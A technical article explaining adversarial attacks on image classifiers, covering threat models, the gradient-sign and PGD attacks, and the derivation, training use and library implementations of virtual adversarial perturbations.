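# Virtual adversarial perturbations and elastic-deformation attacks on image classifiers

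## Threat models and the gradient-sign attack

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes an image's pixel values and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat", "truck" or "frog". Small, deliberate changes to the pixels can make it assign a high probability to a wrong class, even though a person would still give the altered image its original label. Researchers call such an image an adversarial example.

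Virtual adversarial perturbations and elastic deformations are two kinds of image change that can make a classifier err. A virtual adversarial perturbation is a small change to the pixel values that shifts the classifier's whole set of output probabilities as far as possible. It can be computed without knowing the correct label. An elastic-deformation attack bends the image without changing its colours, moving pixels short distances in a smooth pattern until the classifier errs. The elastic-net attack has a similar name but does not bend the image. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018), the manual of an open-source attack library, lists the virtual adversarial method, a spatial transformation attack and the elastic-net attack separately. The gradient-sign attack, an older and simpler method that changes every pixel by the same amount, is the easiest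 introduction to all of these.

### From pixels to probabilities

A classifier receives an image as a long list of numbers $x$, one for each colour value of each pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers. From these the network computes one score per class, the logit $z_i$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

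$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The class with the largest probability is the classifier's answer.

A loss function measures how badly the probabilities fit the true label $y$. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, $L = -\log p_y$, which is 0.22 when the true class gets a probability of 0.8 and 2.30 when it gets 0.1. Training computes how the loss changes with each weight of the network and adjusts the weights to reduce it. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and compute how the loss changes with each number in the image. These values form the input gradient, $\nabla_x L$, which has one entry for each number in the image. A positive entry means that raising that pixel value raises the loss. Backpropagation, the algorithm also used in training, computes the input gradient in one forward and one backward pass through the network.

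The input gradient can be computed by hand for a logistic regression classifier with two pixels and two classes. Suppose its logit is $z = 3x_1 + 4x_2 + b$ and the probability of the true class is $1/(1+e^{-z})$. For an image with a logit of 1.386, that probability is 0.80, and the input gradient of the loss is $-(1-0.80)\cdot(3, 4) = (-0.6, -0.8)$. Both entries are negative, so darkening either pixel increases the loss, and darkening the second increases it more.

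### What the attacker may do, know and want

A threat model states what a classifier is meant to be robust against, and a claim of robustness means little without one. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by the same three criteria and by the stage at which the attack happens. It counts adversarial examples as evasion attacks, which happen after training, when the attacker controls only the model's inputs.

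For images, the capability that matters is the permitted set, which contains every altered version $x'$ of an image $x$ that the attacker may submit. Most work allows any $x'$ within some distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. The distance is usually a norm of the pixel change $\delta = x' - x$, and three norms are common. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute entry of $\delta$, the L2 norm is its Euclidean length, and the L1 norm is the sum of its absolute entries. Suppose an image has four pixels and the attacker adds 0.1 to each. The L-infinity norm of the change is 0.1, the L2 norm is 0.2 and the L1 norm is 0.4. If the attacker instead adds 0.4 to only one pixel, all three norms equal 0.4. An L1 limit of 0.4 therefore allows both changes, while an L-infinity limit of 0.1 allows only the smaller change spread across all four pixels.

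On real images, the norms differ much more. A common limit for CIFAR-10 is an L-infinity norm of 8/255, or eight levels on the usual 256-level brightness scale. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by that much gives an L2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the common L2 limit of 0.5.

Norm limits rest on the assumption that a small change does not alter what the picture shows. This assumption can fail if the limit is loose. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image uniform grey, leaving no classifier able to do well. Norm limits can also leave out changes that attackers make. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) describes wider permitted sets. In one, the attacker may change a given image in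 any way that preserves its content. In another, the attacker may submit any image with the required content, such as any picture of a cat. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits match real threats poorly, but defend them on the grounds that a model which fails even there will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker, and that the sets are precise enough to test against.

An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker has the model and all its parameters, to black-box access, where the attacker can at most query the model or craft the attack on a substitute and hope that it also works on the target. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century. Robustness to a white-box attacker implies robustness to a black-box one, but not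 vice versa.

An attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). Sometimes only one type of error is useful. For example, a malware author wants a detector to classify malware as harmless, but has no interest in making it flag harmless software.

The three parts also determine what counts as breaking a defence. If a defence is claimed to withstand L2 changes of length up to 1.5, beating it with a longer change reveals something useful about its limits but does not refute the claim. However, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) uses "threat model" for the permitted set alone, so two papers can name the same threat model but make different assumptions about what the attacker knows.

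### Deriving the gradient-sign attack

Suppose now that the attacker has white-box access, wants any wrong answer, and may change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$. The attacker would like the $\delta$ that raises the loss most. For a deep network nobody can solve that problem exactly, so Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the loss with its linear approximation around the original image:

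$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i, \qquad g = \nabla_x L(x)$$

The first term is fixed. In the sum, each pixel contributes its own product $g_i \delta_i$, and the L-infinity limit constrains each $\delta_i$ separately, so the attacker can maximise the products one by one. Each is largest when $\delta_i$ has the same sign as $g_i$ and is as big as the limit allows. The altered image is therefore

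$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x))$$

and the linear approximation predicts that the loss rises by $\epsilon$ times the L1 norm of the gradient. The size of each gradient entry has dropped out of the formula, and only its sign is left. This is the gradient-sign attack, or FGSM, short for fast gradient sign method.

For the two-pixel classifier both gradient entries are negative, so the attack darkens both pixels equally. With a step of 0.212 per pixel, the change has a Euclidean length of 0.3. The logit falls by $0.212 \times (3 + 4)$, or 1.485 before rounding the step, from 1.386 to about −0.099. The probability of the true class drops from 0.80 to 0.475, and since that is below one half the label flips. (The calculation ignores pixel limits. On a real image the attacker has to keep every value between 0 and 1, and a pixel that is already almost black cannot get much darker.)

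The linear approximation underestimates the loss after the step here, giving 0.520 when the true figure is 0.744. But the direction it gives is exactly right, because in logistic regression the loss rises whenever the logit falls, and no other change within the same L-infinity limit lowers the logit further. Goodfellow and colleagues make the same point about their own logistic model, which distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. A gradient-sign step of 0.25 raised that rate to 99%.

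The attack is so strong on real images because they have many more than two pixels. If a linear model has $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the step moves the logit by $\epsilon m n$. The effect on the logit therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the L-infinity norm of the change stays at $\epsilon$. Thousands of changes too faint to notice can add up to a large change in the logit. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues found that a step of 0.25 made a maxout network (one whose units each output the largest of several linear functions) misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. This step is visible, but people can still read the digits. On GoogLeNet, a much larger network for photographs, they changed the predicted class with a step of 0.007, about the smallest difference that an 8-bit image file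 can record.

Goodfellow and colleagues took these results as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions, but that explanation has not held up well. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* treats the network as roughly linear between an image and its altered version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by counting the linear pieces a network has along a line from the image, and found significantly more in the gradient-sign direction than in random directions. The derivation is best read as a working method for producing adversarial examples rather than an explanation of why they exist.

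### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

If the loss surface bends, one long step can miss a high point that several short steps would reach. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, starts at the original image or at a random point in the permitted set and takes many small gradient steps. After each one it projects the result back to the nearest permitted image:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t))\right)$$

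Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection. For an L-infinity limit, the projection clips each entry of the total change to the range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$. For an L2 limit, it shortens the change to length $\epsilon$ if it is longer. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the runs ended at many different points but with nearly the same loss. They conjectured from this that no other attack using only gradients would find images with much higher loss than PGD does.

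In adversarial training, each step attacks the current model and then adjusts its weights to lower the loss on the resulting images. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on an equal mix of clean and gradient-sign examples, and its error rate on gradient-sign examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained on images with random noise of the same size still erred on 86.2% or 90.4% of the attacked images, depending on the kind of noise. Mądry and colleagues formulated adversarial training as finding the weights that minimise the largest loss an attacker can cause within the permitted set. They found that, with large steps, networks trained only on gradient-sign examples learned to classify those images but had no robustness against PGD. Training against PGD worked better but required larger networks, and some small ones assigned every image to the same class.

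The usual measure for such a model is its adversarial accuracy, the share of test images it still classifies correctly after a given attack at a given strength. This accuracy depends heavily on the attack. Mądry and colleagues tested their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network at a limit of 8/255 and got the following figures.

| Attack, with full access to the network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
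| Gradient-sign attack | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

Every row uses the same network and the same permitted set. The attacker's knowledge makes a difference of similar size. When the seven-step attack used the gradients of a separately trained copy, accuracy was 64.2% instead of 50.0%. Each figure is an upper limit on the model's accuracy against the best possible attack, and a weak or badly coded attack makes the model look more robust than it is. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016), in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, therefore ask researchers to report the attack and all its settings beside every accuracy.

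PGD can overestimate a model's robustness. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction in which to change the image. Croce and Hein showed this on a published CIFAR-10 defence by dividing all its logits by a constant, which does not change its predictions. The gradients were then no longer rounded to zero, and PGD estimated the model's robustness much more accurately. To fix this, they proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes two improved versions of PGD and one attack that needs no gradients. They ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers and got lower accuracies than the papers had reported in all but two cases, by more than ten percentage points for 13 models.

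AutoAttack has since become the common standard. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveys the 98 CIFAR-10 models that the RobustBench leaderboard lists at the 8/255 limit. Their average adversarial accuracy under AutoAttack is 53.44%, and the best model reaches 75.28%. That model is less accurate on unaltered images than the best ordinary model, classifying 93.6% correctly compared with 99.5%. The choice of attack affects measured accuracy even for this model, since *MeanSparse* (2024), which introduced it, reports 78.21% under 50 steps of PGD.

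An accuracy of 100% under attack may not be attainable. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reached 73.71% on CIFAR-10, then showed people the attacked images that the model still got wrong. People also misclassified many of them. Some images within the customary perturbation limit therefore no longer match their labels, so they are not adversarial examples by the definition above.

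All the attacks described so far search a permitted set of images for the one that gives the highest loss for the true label. Virtual adversarial perturbations also limit the size of the change, using the L2 norm, but they maximise the KL divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities after the change are from those before it. This calculation does not use the true label. Elastic-deformation attacks still aim for a wrong answer but use a different permitted set. Instead of adding to pixel values, the attacker chooses a displacement field, which gives each pixel an offset to the position its new value is taken from.

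## How a virtual adversarial perturbation is computed

The search for a virtual adversarial perturbation uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much the classifier's output has changed, because there is no true label to compare the output with.

### KL divergence and the definition

Suppose a classifier assigns the probabilities $p_k$ to the classes before a change and $q_k$ after it. The KL divergence is

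$$\mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,q] = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Each class contributes the logarithm of the ratio of its old probability to its new one, multiplied by the old probability. The sum of these terms is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For a two-class output that moves from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.5 and 0.5, the sum is 0.193. The reverse move gives 0.223, so the order of the distributions matters.

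KL divergence measures how much the classifier's output changes, regardless of whether the prediction is correct. If the output moves from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.95 and 0.05, the KL divergence is 0.140, even though the predicted class stays the same and the classifier becomes more confident in it.

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, defined the virtual adversarial perturbation as the pixel change that maximises this quantity within an L2 limit. They write the change as $r$ rather than $\delta$:

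$$r_{\text{vadv}} = \underset{\|r\|_2 \le \epsilon}{\arg\max}\ \mathrm{KL}\big[\,p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y|x+r)\,\big]$$

Here $p(y|x)$ stands for the whole list of output probabilities for the image $x$.

In *Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) explain the word "virtual" by comparing this definition with the ordinary attack. Both use the change to the image that moves the model's output furthest from a reference distribution. In the ordinary attack, the reference assigns a probability of one to the true label and zero to everything else, so the KL divergence reduces to a single term, $-\log p_y$, which is the cross-entropy loss. For an unlabelled image the true distribution is unknown, so Miyato and colleagues use the model's own current output as a stand-in, or "virtual", label. They argue that this is reasonable when the model has trained on many labelled examples,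 because its output should then be close to the true distribution.

A virtual adversarial perturbation is not always an adversarial example in the sense used so far. It is computed from the model's prediction instead of the true label, so if the model confidently mistakes a truck for a car, the perturbation moves the output away from "car" and may well make the answer correct. The definition also does not require the predicted class to change.

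### Why a single gradient step has no direction

The linear approximation behind the gradient-sign attack fails here because the gradient of the KL divergence is zero at $r = 0$. The two distributions are identical at that point, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero, and a smooth function has zero gradient at its minimum. A gradient-sign step therefore leaves the image unchanged.

The cancellation also shows up in the formula. Differentiating the KL divergence at $r = 0$ gives

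$$-\sum_k p_k \nabla_x \log p_k = -\sum_k \nabla_x p_k = -\nabla_x \sum_k p_k = 0$$

because the probabilities always add up to one. With a true label, only one of the terms is present, and there is nothing to cancel it.

The first term of the Taylor expansion that can tell one direction from another is therefore the quadratic one:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[\,p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y|x+r)\,\big] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^{\top} H r$$

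$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the KL divergence with respect to $r$, taken at $r = 0$. It has one row and one column for every number in the image. Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018), in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, who built an attack on the same expansion, give an explicit formula for it:

$$H = \sum_k p_k\, g_k g_k^{\top}$$

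where $g_k$ is the input gradient of the loss that the image would have if class $k$ were its label. Statisticians know this matrix as the Fisher information. Multiplying it by $r$ on both sides gives $\sum_k p_k (g_k \cdot r)^2$, so the quadratic term averages the squared changes in the classes' log-probabilities, using the current probabilities as weights. No term can be negative, which will matter below.

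What remains is to find the $r$ of length at most $\epsilon$ that makes $r^{\top} H r$ largest. The eigenvectors of a matrix are the directions it stretches without turning, and the eigenvalue $\lambda$ of each is the factor by which it stretches. The eigenvectors of $H$ are at right angles to each other, so any $r$ splits into components $c_1, c_2, \dots$ along them, and

$$r^{\top} H r = \lambda_1 c_1^2 + \lambda_2 c_2^2 + \cdots, \qquad c_1^2 + c_2^2 + \cdots \le \epsilon^2$$

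The limit on the length of $r$ caps the sum of its squared components along the eigenvectors at $\epsilon^2$. The approximate KL divergence weights each squared component by its eigenvalue, so it is largest when $r$ has length $\epsilon$ and lies along the dominant eigenvector $u_1$, which has the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_1$. The approximate divergence is then $\tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2\lambda_1$.

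This holds only where the quadratic approximation is accurate. Osada, Ahsan and colleagues (2020), in *Regularization with Latent Space Virtual Adversarial Training*, point out that the approximation requires a very small $r$, and treat this as a weakness of the method. In practice, the limit $\epsilon$ on the length of $r$ is often not that small. Miyato and colleagues got their best validation results on the MNIST digits with $\epsilon = 2$, the length of a change that turns four pixels from black to white. At that distance, the eigenvector is a sensible direction to try but is not guaranteed to be the best one.

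### Power iteration and the finite difference

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so $H$ has about 9.4 million entries, and computing all its eigenvectors takes time that grows with the cube of the number of values. Miyato and colleagues use two standard numerical methods to avoid both constructing $H$ and computing all its eigenvectors.

Power iteration finds the dominant eigenvector $u_1$ by starting from a random direction $d$ of length one and repeatedly replacing it with $Hd$, scaled back to length one. Each round multiplies the component of $d$ along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so the component along $u_1$ grows relative to the others. If $\lambda_1$ is ten times $\lambda_2$ and $d$ starts with equal components along both eigenvectors, their ratio is 10 to 1 after one round and 100 to 1 after two. If the two eigenvalues are nearly equal, convergence takes many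 rounds. The method fails only if the random start is exactly perpendicular to $u_1$, which practically never happens.

Power iteration needs only the product $Hd$, never $H$ itself. Since $H$ describes how the gradient of the KL divergence changes as one moves away from the image, a finite difference approximates the product. One computes the gradient at a small offset $\xi d$, subtracts the gradient at zero, and divides by $\xi$:

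$$Hd \approx \frac{\nabla_r \mathrm{KL}\,\big|_{r=\xi d} - \nabla_r \mathrm{KL}\,\big|_{r=0}}{\xi} = \frac{\nabla_r \mathrm{KL}\,\big|_{r=\xi d}}{\xi}$$

The gradient at zero vanishes, so the finite difference needs only one gradient evaluation instead of two. Dividing by $\xi$ is also unnecessary because the next step scales the vector to length one. One round of power iteration therefore means moving the image slightly in a random direction, away from the point where the gradient of the KL divergence is zero, and computing an ordinary gradient at the new point.

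The size of the nudge, $\xi$, must be small enough for the quadratic approximation to be accurate and large enough not to be lost to the computer's rounding. Miyato and colleagues set $\xi$ to one millionth in their 2017 experiments.

The product can also be computed without a finite difference. Miyato and colleagues mention an exact method for neural networks, but they did not use it in 2015 because it was awkward to implement in some of the software of the time. Zhao and colleagues use the formula for $H$ above, which gives $Hd = \sum_k p_k (g_k \cdot d)\, g_k$. This avoids the offset $\xi$ but takes one gradient per class, which is slow for ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes. Their power iteration took 48 seconds there when it summed over every class. Drawing a random sample of classes, about a fifth as many as the total, cut this to about three seconds.

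### The algorithm and its cost

With the finite difference, the whole computation for one image is as follows.

1. Run the image $x$ through the network and store the output probabilities $p(y|x)$.
2. Draw a random direction $d$ and scale it to length one.
3. Run the nudged image $x + \xi d$ through the network and compute the KL divergence between the stored probabilities and the new ones.
4. Backpropagate to get the gradient of that KL divergence with respect to the pixel change, scale the gradient to length one, and make it the new $d$.
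5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until they have run $K$ times in total.
6. Return $r = \epsilon d$.

Computing the perturbation takes $K + 1$ forward passes and $K$ backward passes. With $K = 1$, that is two forward passes and one backward pass, while the gradient-sign attack takes one of each. Training already includes a forward pass on the unaltered image, and code from the research institute Idiap reuses those outputs in step 3, so finding the perturbation adds only one forward pass and one backward pass. The attack library CleverHans uses one iteration and an offset of one millionth by default.

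Step 6 of the boxed algorithm in the 2017 paper omits the factor $\epsilon$, although the formulas in the text include it. Code that follows the box literally would always produce a perturbation of length one.

### How many iterations are enough

Miyato and colleagues trained networks on perturbations computed with different numbers of iterations, $K$, using MNIST with all labels and, separately, CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labelled images and the rest unlabelled. With $K = 0$, the perturbation is a random vector of length $\epsilon$. Going from zero iterations to one greatly improved the networks' smoothness, measured using the KL divergence, but more iterations brought no further gain. Test error on CIFAR-10 followed the same pattern.

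| Power iterations | Test error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14.18% (±0.38) |
| 2 | 14.19% (±0.16) |
| 4 | 14.25% (±0.18) |

The differences are much smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Miyato and colleagues infer that $\lambda_1$ must have been far larger than $\lambda_2$ in their experiments. They add that nothing guarantees this for other datasets and models, where one iteration may not be enough.

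The formula for $H$ suggests that the plateau could appear even without such a large gap. The weighted gradients $p_k g_k$ sum to zero, by the same cancellation as before, so with ten classes $H$ has at most nine positive eigenvalues. On CIFAR-10, a small change along at least 3,063 of the 3,072 independent directions therefore has no effect on the output, to this order of approximation. A random direction lies almost entirely in the space spanned by these directions. One multiplication by $H$ removes that component, and further iterations only change the relative weights of the remaining directions, of which there are at most nine.

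Suppose that the largest eigenvalue is 2, that the other eight are 1, and that the random start has equal components along all nine eigenvectors. Under the quadratic approximation, a random direction achieves on average about 0.2% of the largest possible KL divergence. One iteration raises this to 67%, two to 83% and four to 98%. The first iteration provides most of the gain even though $\lambda_1$ is only twice $\lambda_2$, but it still leaves the KL divergence a third below its maximum.

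Training may not require that last third, but it is needed to find the worst that a change of length $\epsilon$ can do to a finished model. The test errors in the table are little help in judging that worst case. In 2015, Miyato and colleagues used five iterations to measure how smooth their networks were on small synthetic datasets, even for networks they had trained with one. Later work has mostly kept the single iteration. *Adversarial Transformations for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019), which applies power iteration to the parameters of image transformations instead of to pixel values, uses one and cites Miyato and colleagues as the reason. *Geometry-Aware Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot Automatic Modulation Recognition* (2026) also uses one, for a network that identifies how a radio signal has been modulated.

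### The sign that the approximation loses

The approximation also has the same value at $u_1$ and $-u_1$, because reversing $r$ changes the sign of both factors of $r$ in $r^{\top} H r$. If $u_1$ maximises it, so does $-u_1$, but the true KL divergence usually differs between the two. More iterations cannot fix this. The two-pixel classifier from the previous section is simple enough to show how large the difference is.

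Its logit is $z = 3x_1 + 4x_2 + b$, and for the image in question $z = 1.386$ and the true class has a probability of 0.80. Write $w = (3, 4)$ for the weights, a vector of length 5. The loss gradient is $(-0.6, -0.8)$ if the true class is the label and $(2.4, 3.2)$ if the other class is. Putting both into the formula for $H$, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, gives

$$H = 0.8 \times 0.2 \times w w^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.44 & 1.92 \\ 1.92 & 2.56 \end{pmatrix}$$

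The eigenvalues are 4 and 0, and the dominant eigenvector is $(0.6, 0.8)$, the direction of the weights. For a perturbation of size $\epsilon = 0.3$ in either direction along this eigenvector, the approximate KL divergence is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.3^2 \times 4 = 0.18$. The exact KL divergences are also easy to compute for a model this small.

| | Towards the boundary | Away from the boundary |
|---|---|---|
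| Pixel change | (−0.18, −0.24) | (+0.18, +0.24) |
| New logit | −0.114 | 2.886 |
| New probability of the true class | 0.472 | 0.947 |
| KL divergence, approximate | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| KL divergence, exact | 0.228 | 0.131 |
| Predicted label | Flips | Stays the same |

Darkening the pixels moves the image across the decision boundary, where both classes are equally likely. It lowers the true class's probability slightly more than the gradient-sign step of the same Euclidean length, which left that probability at 0.475. Brightening the pixels by the same amounts makes the classifier more certain of the correct class. Only the darkening fits Miyato and colleagues' definition of the virtual adversarial perturbation, because its exact KL divergence is larger, but the algorithm does not distinguish between the two changes.

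Which one it returns depends on the random start. For this classifier,

$$Hd = 0.16\,(w \cdot d)\, w$$

so after scaling to length one, the result is $(0.6, 0.8)$ if $w \cdot d$ is positive and $(-0.6, -0.8)$ if it is negative. A start of $(1, 0)$ has $w \cdot d = 3$ and ends up pointing away from the boundary. A start of $(0.6, -0.8)$ has $w \cdot d = -1.4$ and ends up pointing towards it. The finite difference behaves in the same way. The exact gradient at the offset is $w$ times the change in the true class's probability caused by the nudge, and that change has the same sign as $w \cdot d$. Random starts fall on either side equally often, so in half of all runs the algorithm returns the change that leaves the label alone.

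A second iteration leaves $\pm(0.6, 0.8)$ unchanged. With more classes, an iteration still multiplies the component of $d$ along $u_1$ by $\lambda_1 > 0$, so it cannot reverse that component's direction.

The numbers above are derived for one two-class model, but the sign ambiguity has been known for some time. Zhao and colleagues observe that an eigenvector determines a line but not which direction to move along it. Their attack reverses the perturbation if the loss for the true label has not risen, so the attacker needs the label. In *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2019) instead compute the KL divergence for both signs and keep the sign that gives the larger value. This needs no label but takes two more forward passes.

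Kim and colleagues also prove that for logistic regression with two classes and a small enough $\epsilon$, the larger KL divergence always lies towards the decision boundary. The difference comes from the third-order term of the Taylor expansion, and to leading order it is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\, p(1-p)(2p-1)\, \epsilon^3 \|w\|^3$$

where $p$ is the probability of the predicted class. For the two-pixel classifier this gives 0.108, fairly close to the exact difference of 0.097. The formula also shows when the sign matters least. At $p = 0.5$ the image sits on the boundary and the difference disappears.

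The two remedies agree on this image because the classifier labels it correctly. When a two-class model misclassifies an image, they choose opposite directions. Choosing the larger KL divergence still moves the image towards the decision boundary, but crossing it would now correct the mistake. Checking the true label's loss instead moves the image further into the wrong class.

Kim and colleagues extend their proof from logistic regression to networks built from piecewise linear functions, on the condition that following the local gradient from the image eventually leads to the decision boundary. They note that this condition can fail because a deep network's output probabilities can fluctuate over short distances. The perturbation with the largest KL divergence may then point toward a nearby peak in these probabilities and away from the boundary. Choosing the better of the perturbation's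 two signs still gives the larger change in the output, but it may not cause a misclassification.

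## Virtual adversarial perturbations in training and as an attack

Miyato and colleagues designed their perturbation for training, so it did not need to cause misclassification. They used it for regularisation, which means adding a term to the training loss to stop a network from fitting its training images too closely and then doing badly on new ones. Their term penalises a network whose output changes sharply when an image changes slightly.

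### The training objective

Virtual adversarial training, or VAT, minimises the sum of two averages:

$$\frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{\text{labelled}} -\log p_y \;+\; \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all}} \mathrm{KL}\big[\,p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y|x+r_{\text{vadv}})\,\big]$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss over the $N_l$ labelled images. The second is the KL divergence caused by the virtual adversarial perturbation, averaged over all $N$ images, including those without labels. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term.

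Each training step computes the perturbation for the current network, then holds both the perturbation and the clean output $p(y|x)$ constant while adjusting the weights. The network can therefore lower the penalty only by moving the perturbed output towards the clean one. In 2015 Miyato and colleagues also tried including the derivative of the perturbation with respect to the weights, but it fluctuated too much to be useful. With one power iteration, a full update takes three backward passes, compared with one in ordinary training.

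For a two-class logistic regression, the penalty on one image is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\epsilon^2\|w\|^2$$

The two-pixel classifier has weights of length 5, so with $\epsilon = 0.3$ the penalty is 0.18 for an image with $p = 0.8$. It rises to 0.28 on the decision boundary, where $p = 0.5$, and falls to 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. VAT therefore acts mostly on images near the boundary. Weight decay, the usual penalty on the squared length of the weights, does not depend on where the images lie.

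In the formula, the penalty is proportional to $\alpha\epsilon^2$ for small $\epsilon$, so doubling $\epsilon$ has the same effect as quadrupling $\alpha$. The method therefore needs little tuning. Miyato and colleagues left $\alpha$ at 1 in all their benchmark experiments and adjusted only $\epsilon$.

Unlabelled images help because they show where the boundary should not run. In a demonstration with eight labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points in a plane, the boundary at first cut through groups of neighbouring points, and the penalty was highest for the points beside it. Training then moved the boundary away from the points until each cluster had a single label. This outcome is right only if gaps in the data separate the true classes.

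### Test errors on clean images

In 2015 Miyato and colleagues compared VAT with other training methods on MNIST, using all the labels. They tuned each method on held-out images and averaged the test error over ten runs.

| Training method | Test error on unaltered images |
|---|---|
| Plain network | 1.11% |
| Random perturbations | 0.843% |
| Adversarial training, L-infinity limit | 0.788% |
| Adversarial training, L2 limit | 0.708% |
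| VAT | 0.637% |

The table shows errors on clean images and doesn't include accuracy under attack. On the 10,000 test digits, VAT made about 64 mistakes and the plain network made 111. Switching from an L-infinity to an L2 limit in adversarial training reduced the number of mistakes by eight, and switching from L2 adversarial training to VAT reduced it by about seven more. The choice of norm mattered about as much here as replacing the true label with the model's own output.

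In their 2017 experiments, Miyato and colleagues found that the advantage over random perturbations was largest when labels were scarce. SVHN, in the table below, is a collection of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset | Labelled images | Error, random perturbations | Error, VAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 6.81% | 1.36% |
| MNIST | 1,000 | 1.58% | 1.27% |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 0.84% | 0.64% |
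| SVHN | 1,000 | 8.41% | 6.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 18.56% | 14.87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 6.30% | 5.81% |

Random perturbations are weaker because they spread the penalty over all directions. Under the quadratic approximation, VAT penalises the largest eigenvalue of $H$, while a random perturbation of the same length penalises, on average, the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the number of pixels. On MNIST, with 784 pixels and at most nine positive eigenvalues, the average random penalty is at most 9/784, or about 1%, of VAT's. A random perturbation would have to be at least nine times as long to match VAT's penalty on average.

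Random directions also make training noisier. On MNIST, the gradient of the random penalty varied up to three times as much, relative to its average size, as that of the VAT penalty. To test whether this noise explained VAT's advantage, Miyato and colleagues averaged nine random perturbations per update, which cuts the noise caused by the random directions to a third, and gave the penalty its best weight, $\alpha = 7$. VAT still did better with one perturbation and $\alpha = 1$. Lower noise therefore explains only part of VAT's advantage, and the choice of direction also matters.

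### From training penalty to attack library

To use the perturbation as an attack, one computes it for a trained network, adds it to a test image and checks whether the predicted label changes. The software libraries CleverHans, Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and Foolbox all include the method among their attacks, and Foolbox describes its version as untargeted. TensorFlow, a general machine-learning framework, provides the perturbation as a setting for training, its original purpose. The developers of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox also say they intend the method to produce training images that make a network smoother, not to cause misclassification.

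The implementations share a name and a source, the 2015 paper, but their default settings differ widely.

| | CleverHans | Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | Foolbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default length $\epsilon$ | 2.0 | 0.1 | None |
| Default iterations | 1 | 10 | None |
| Default offset $\xi$ | One millionth | One millionth | One millionth |

A change of length 0.1, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, alters each value by 0.0018, which is less than half a brightness level. A change of length 2.0 alters each value by about nine levels. The customary L2 limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, so one library's default is a fifth of the limit and the other's is four times the limit. An adversarial accuracy reported "under the virtual adversarial method" therefore means little unless the length is also given.

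The libraries also compute the perturbation differently. CleverHans takes the image and the network's logits and finds the gradient of the KL divergence by backpropagation, so the attacker needs white-box access. The published algorithm for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox uses only forward passes. It adds a random vector of length one to the image, then raises one pixel value at a time by a tiny amount and records how the KL divergence changes. For a CIFAR-10 image, this takes 3,073 forward passes per iteration, or 30,730 for the default ten iterations. The attacker needs only the output probabilities, so the toolbox accepts any classifier for this attack, whereas its version of PGD requires one that supplies loss gradients.

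This algorithm also differs from the power iteration in the previous section. It computes the gradient at a distance of one from the image instead of one millionth, and adds the result to the current direction instead of replacing it. Two libraries can therefore return different perturbations for the same image, length and number of iterations.
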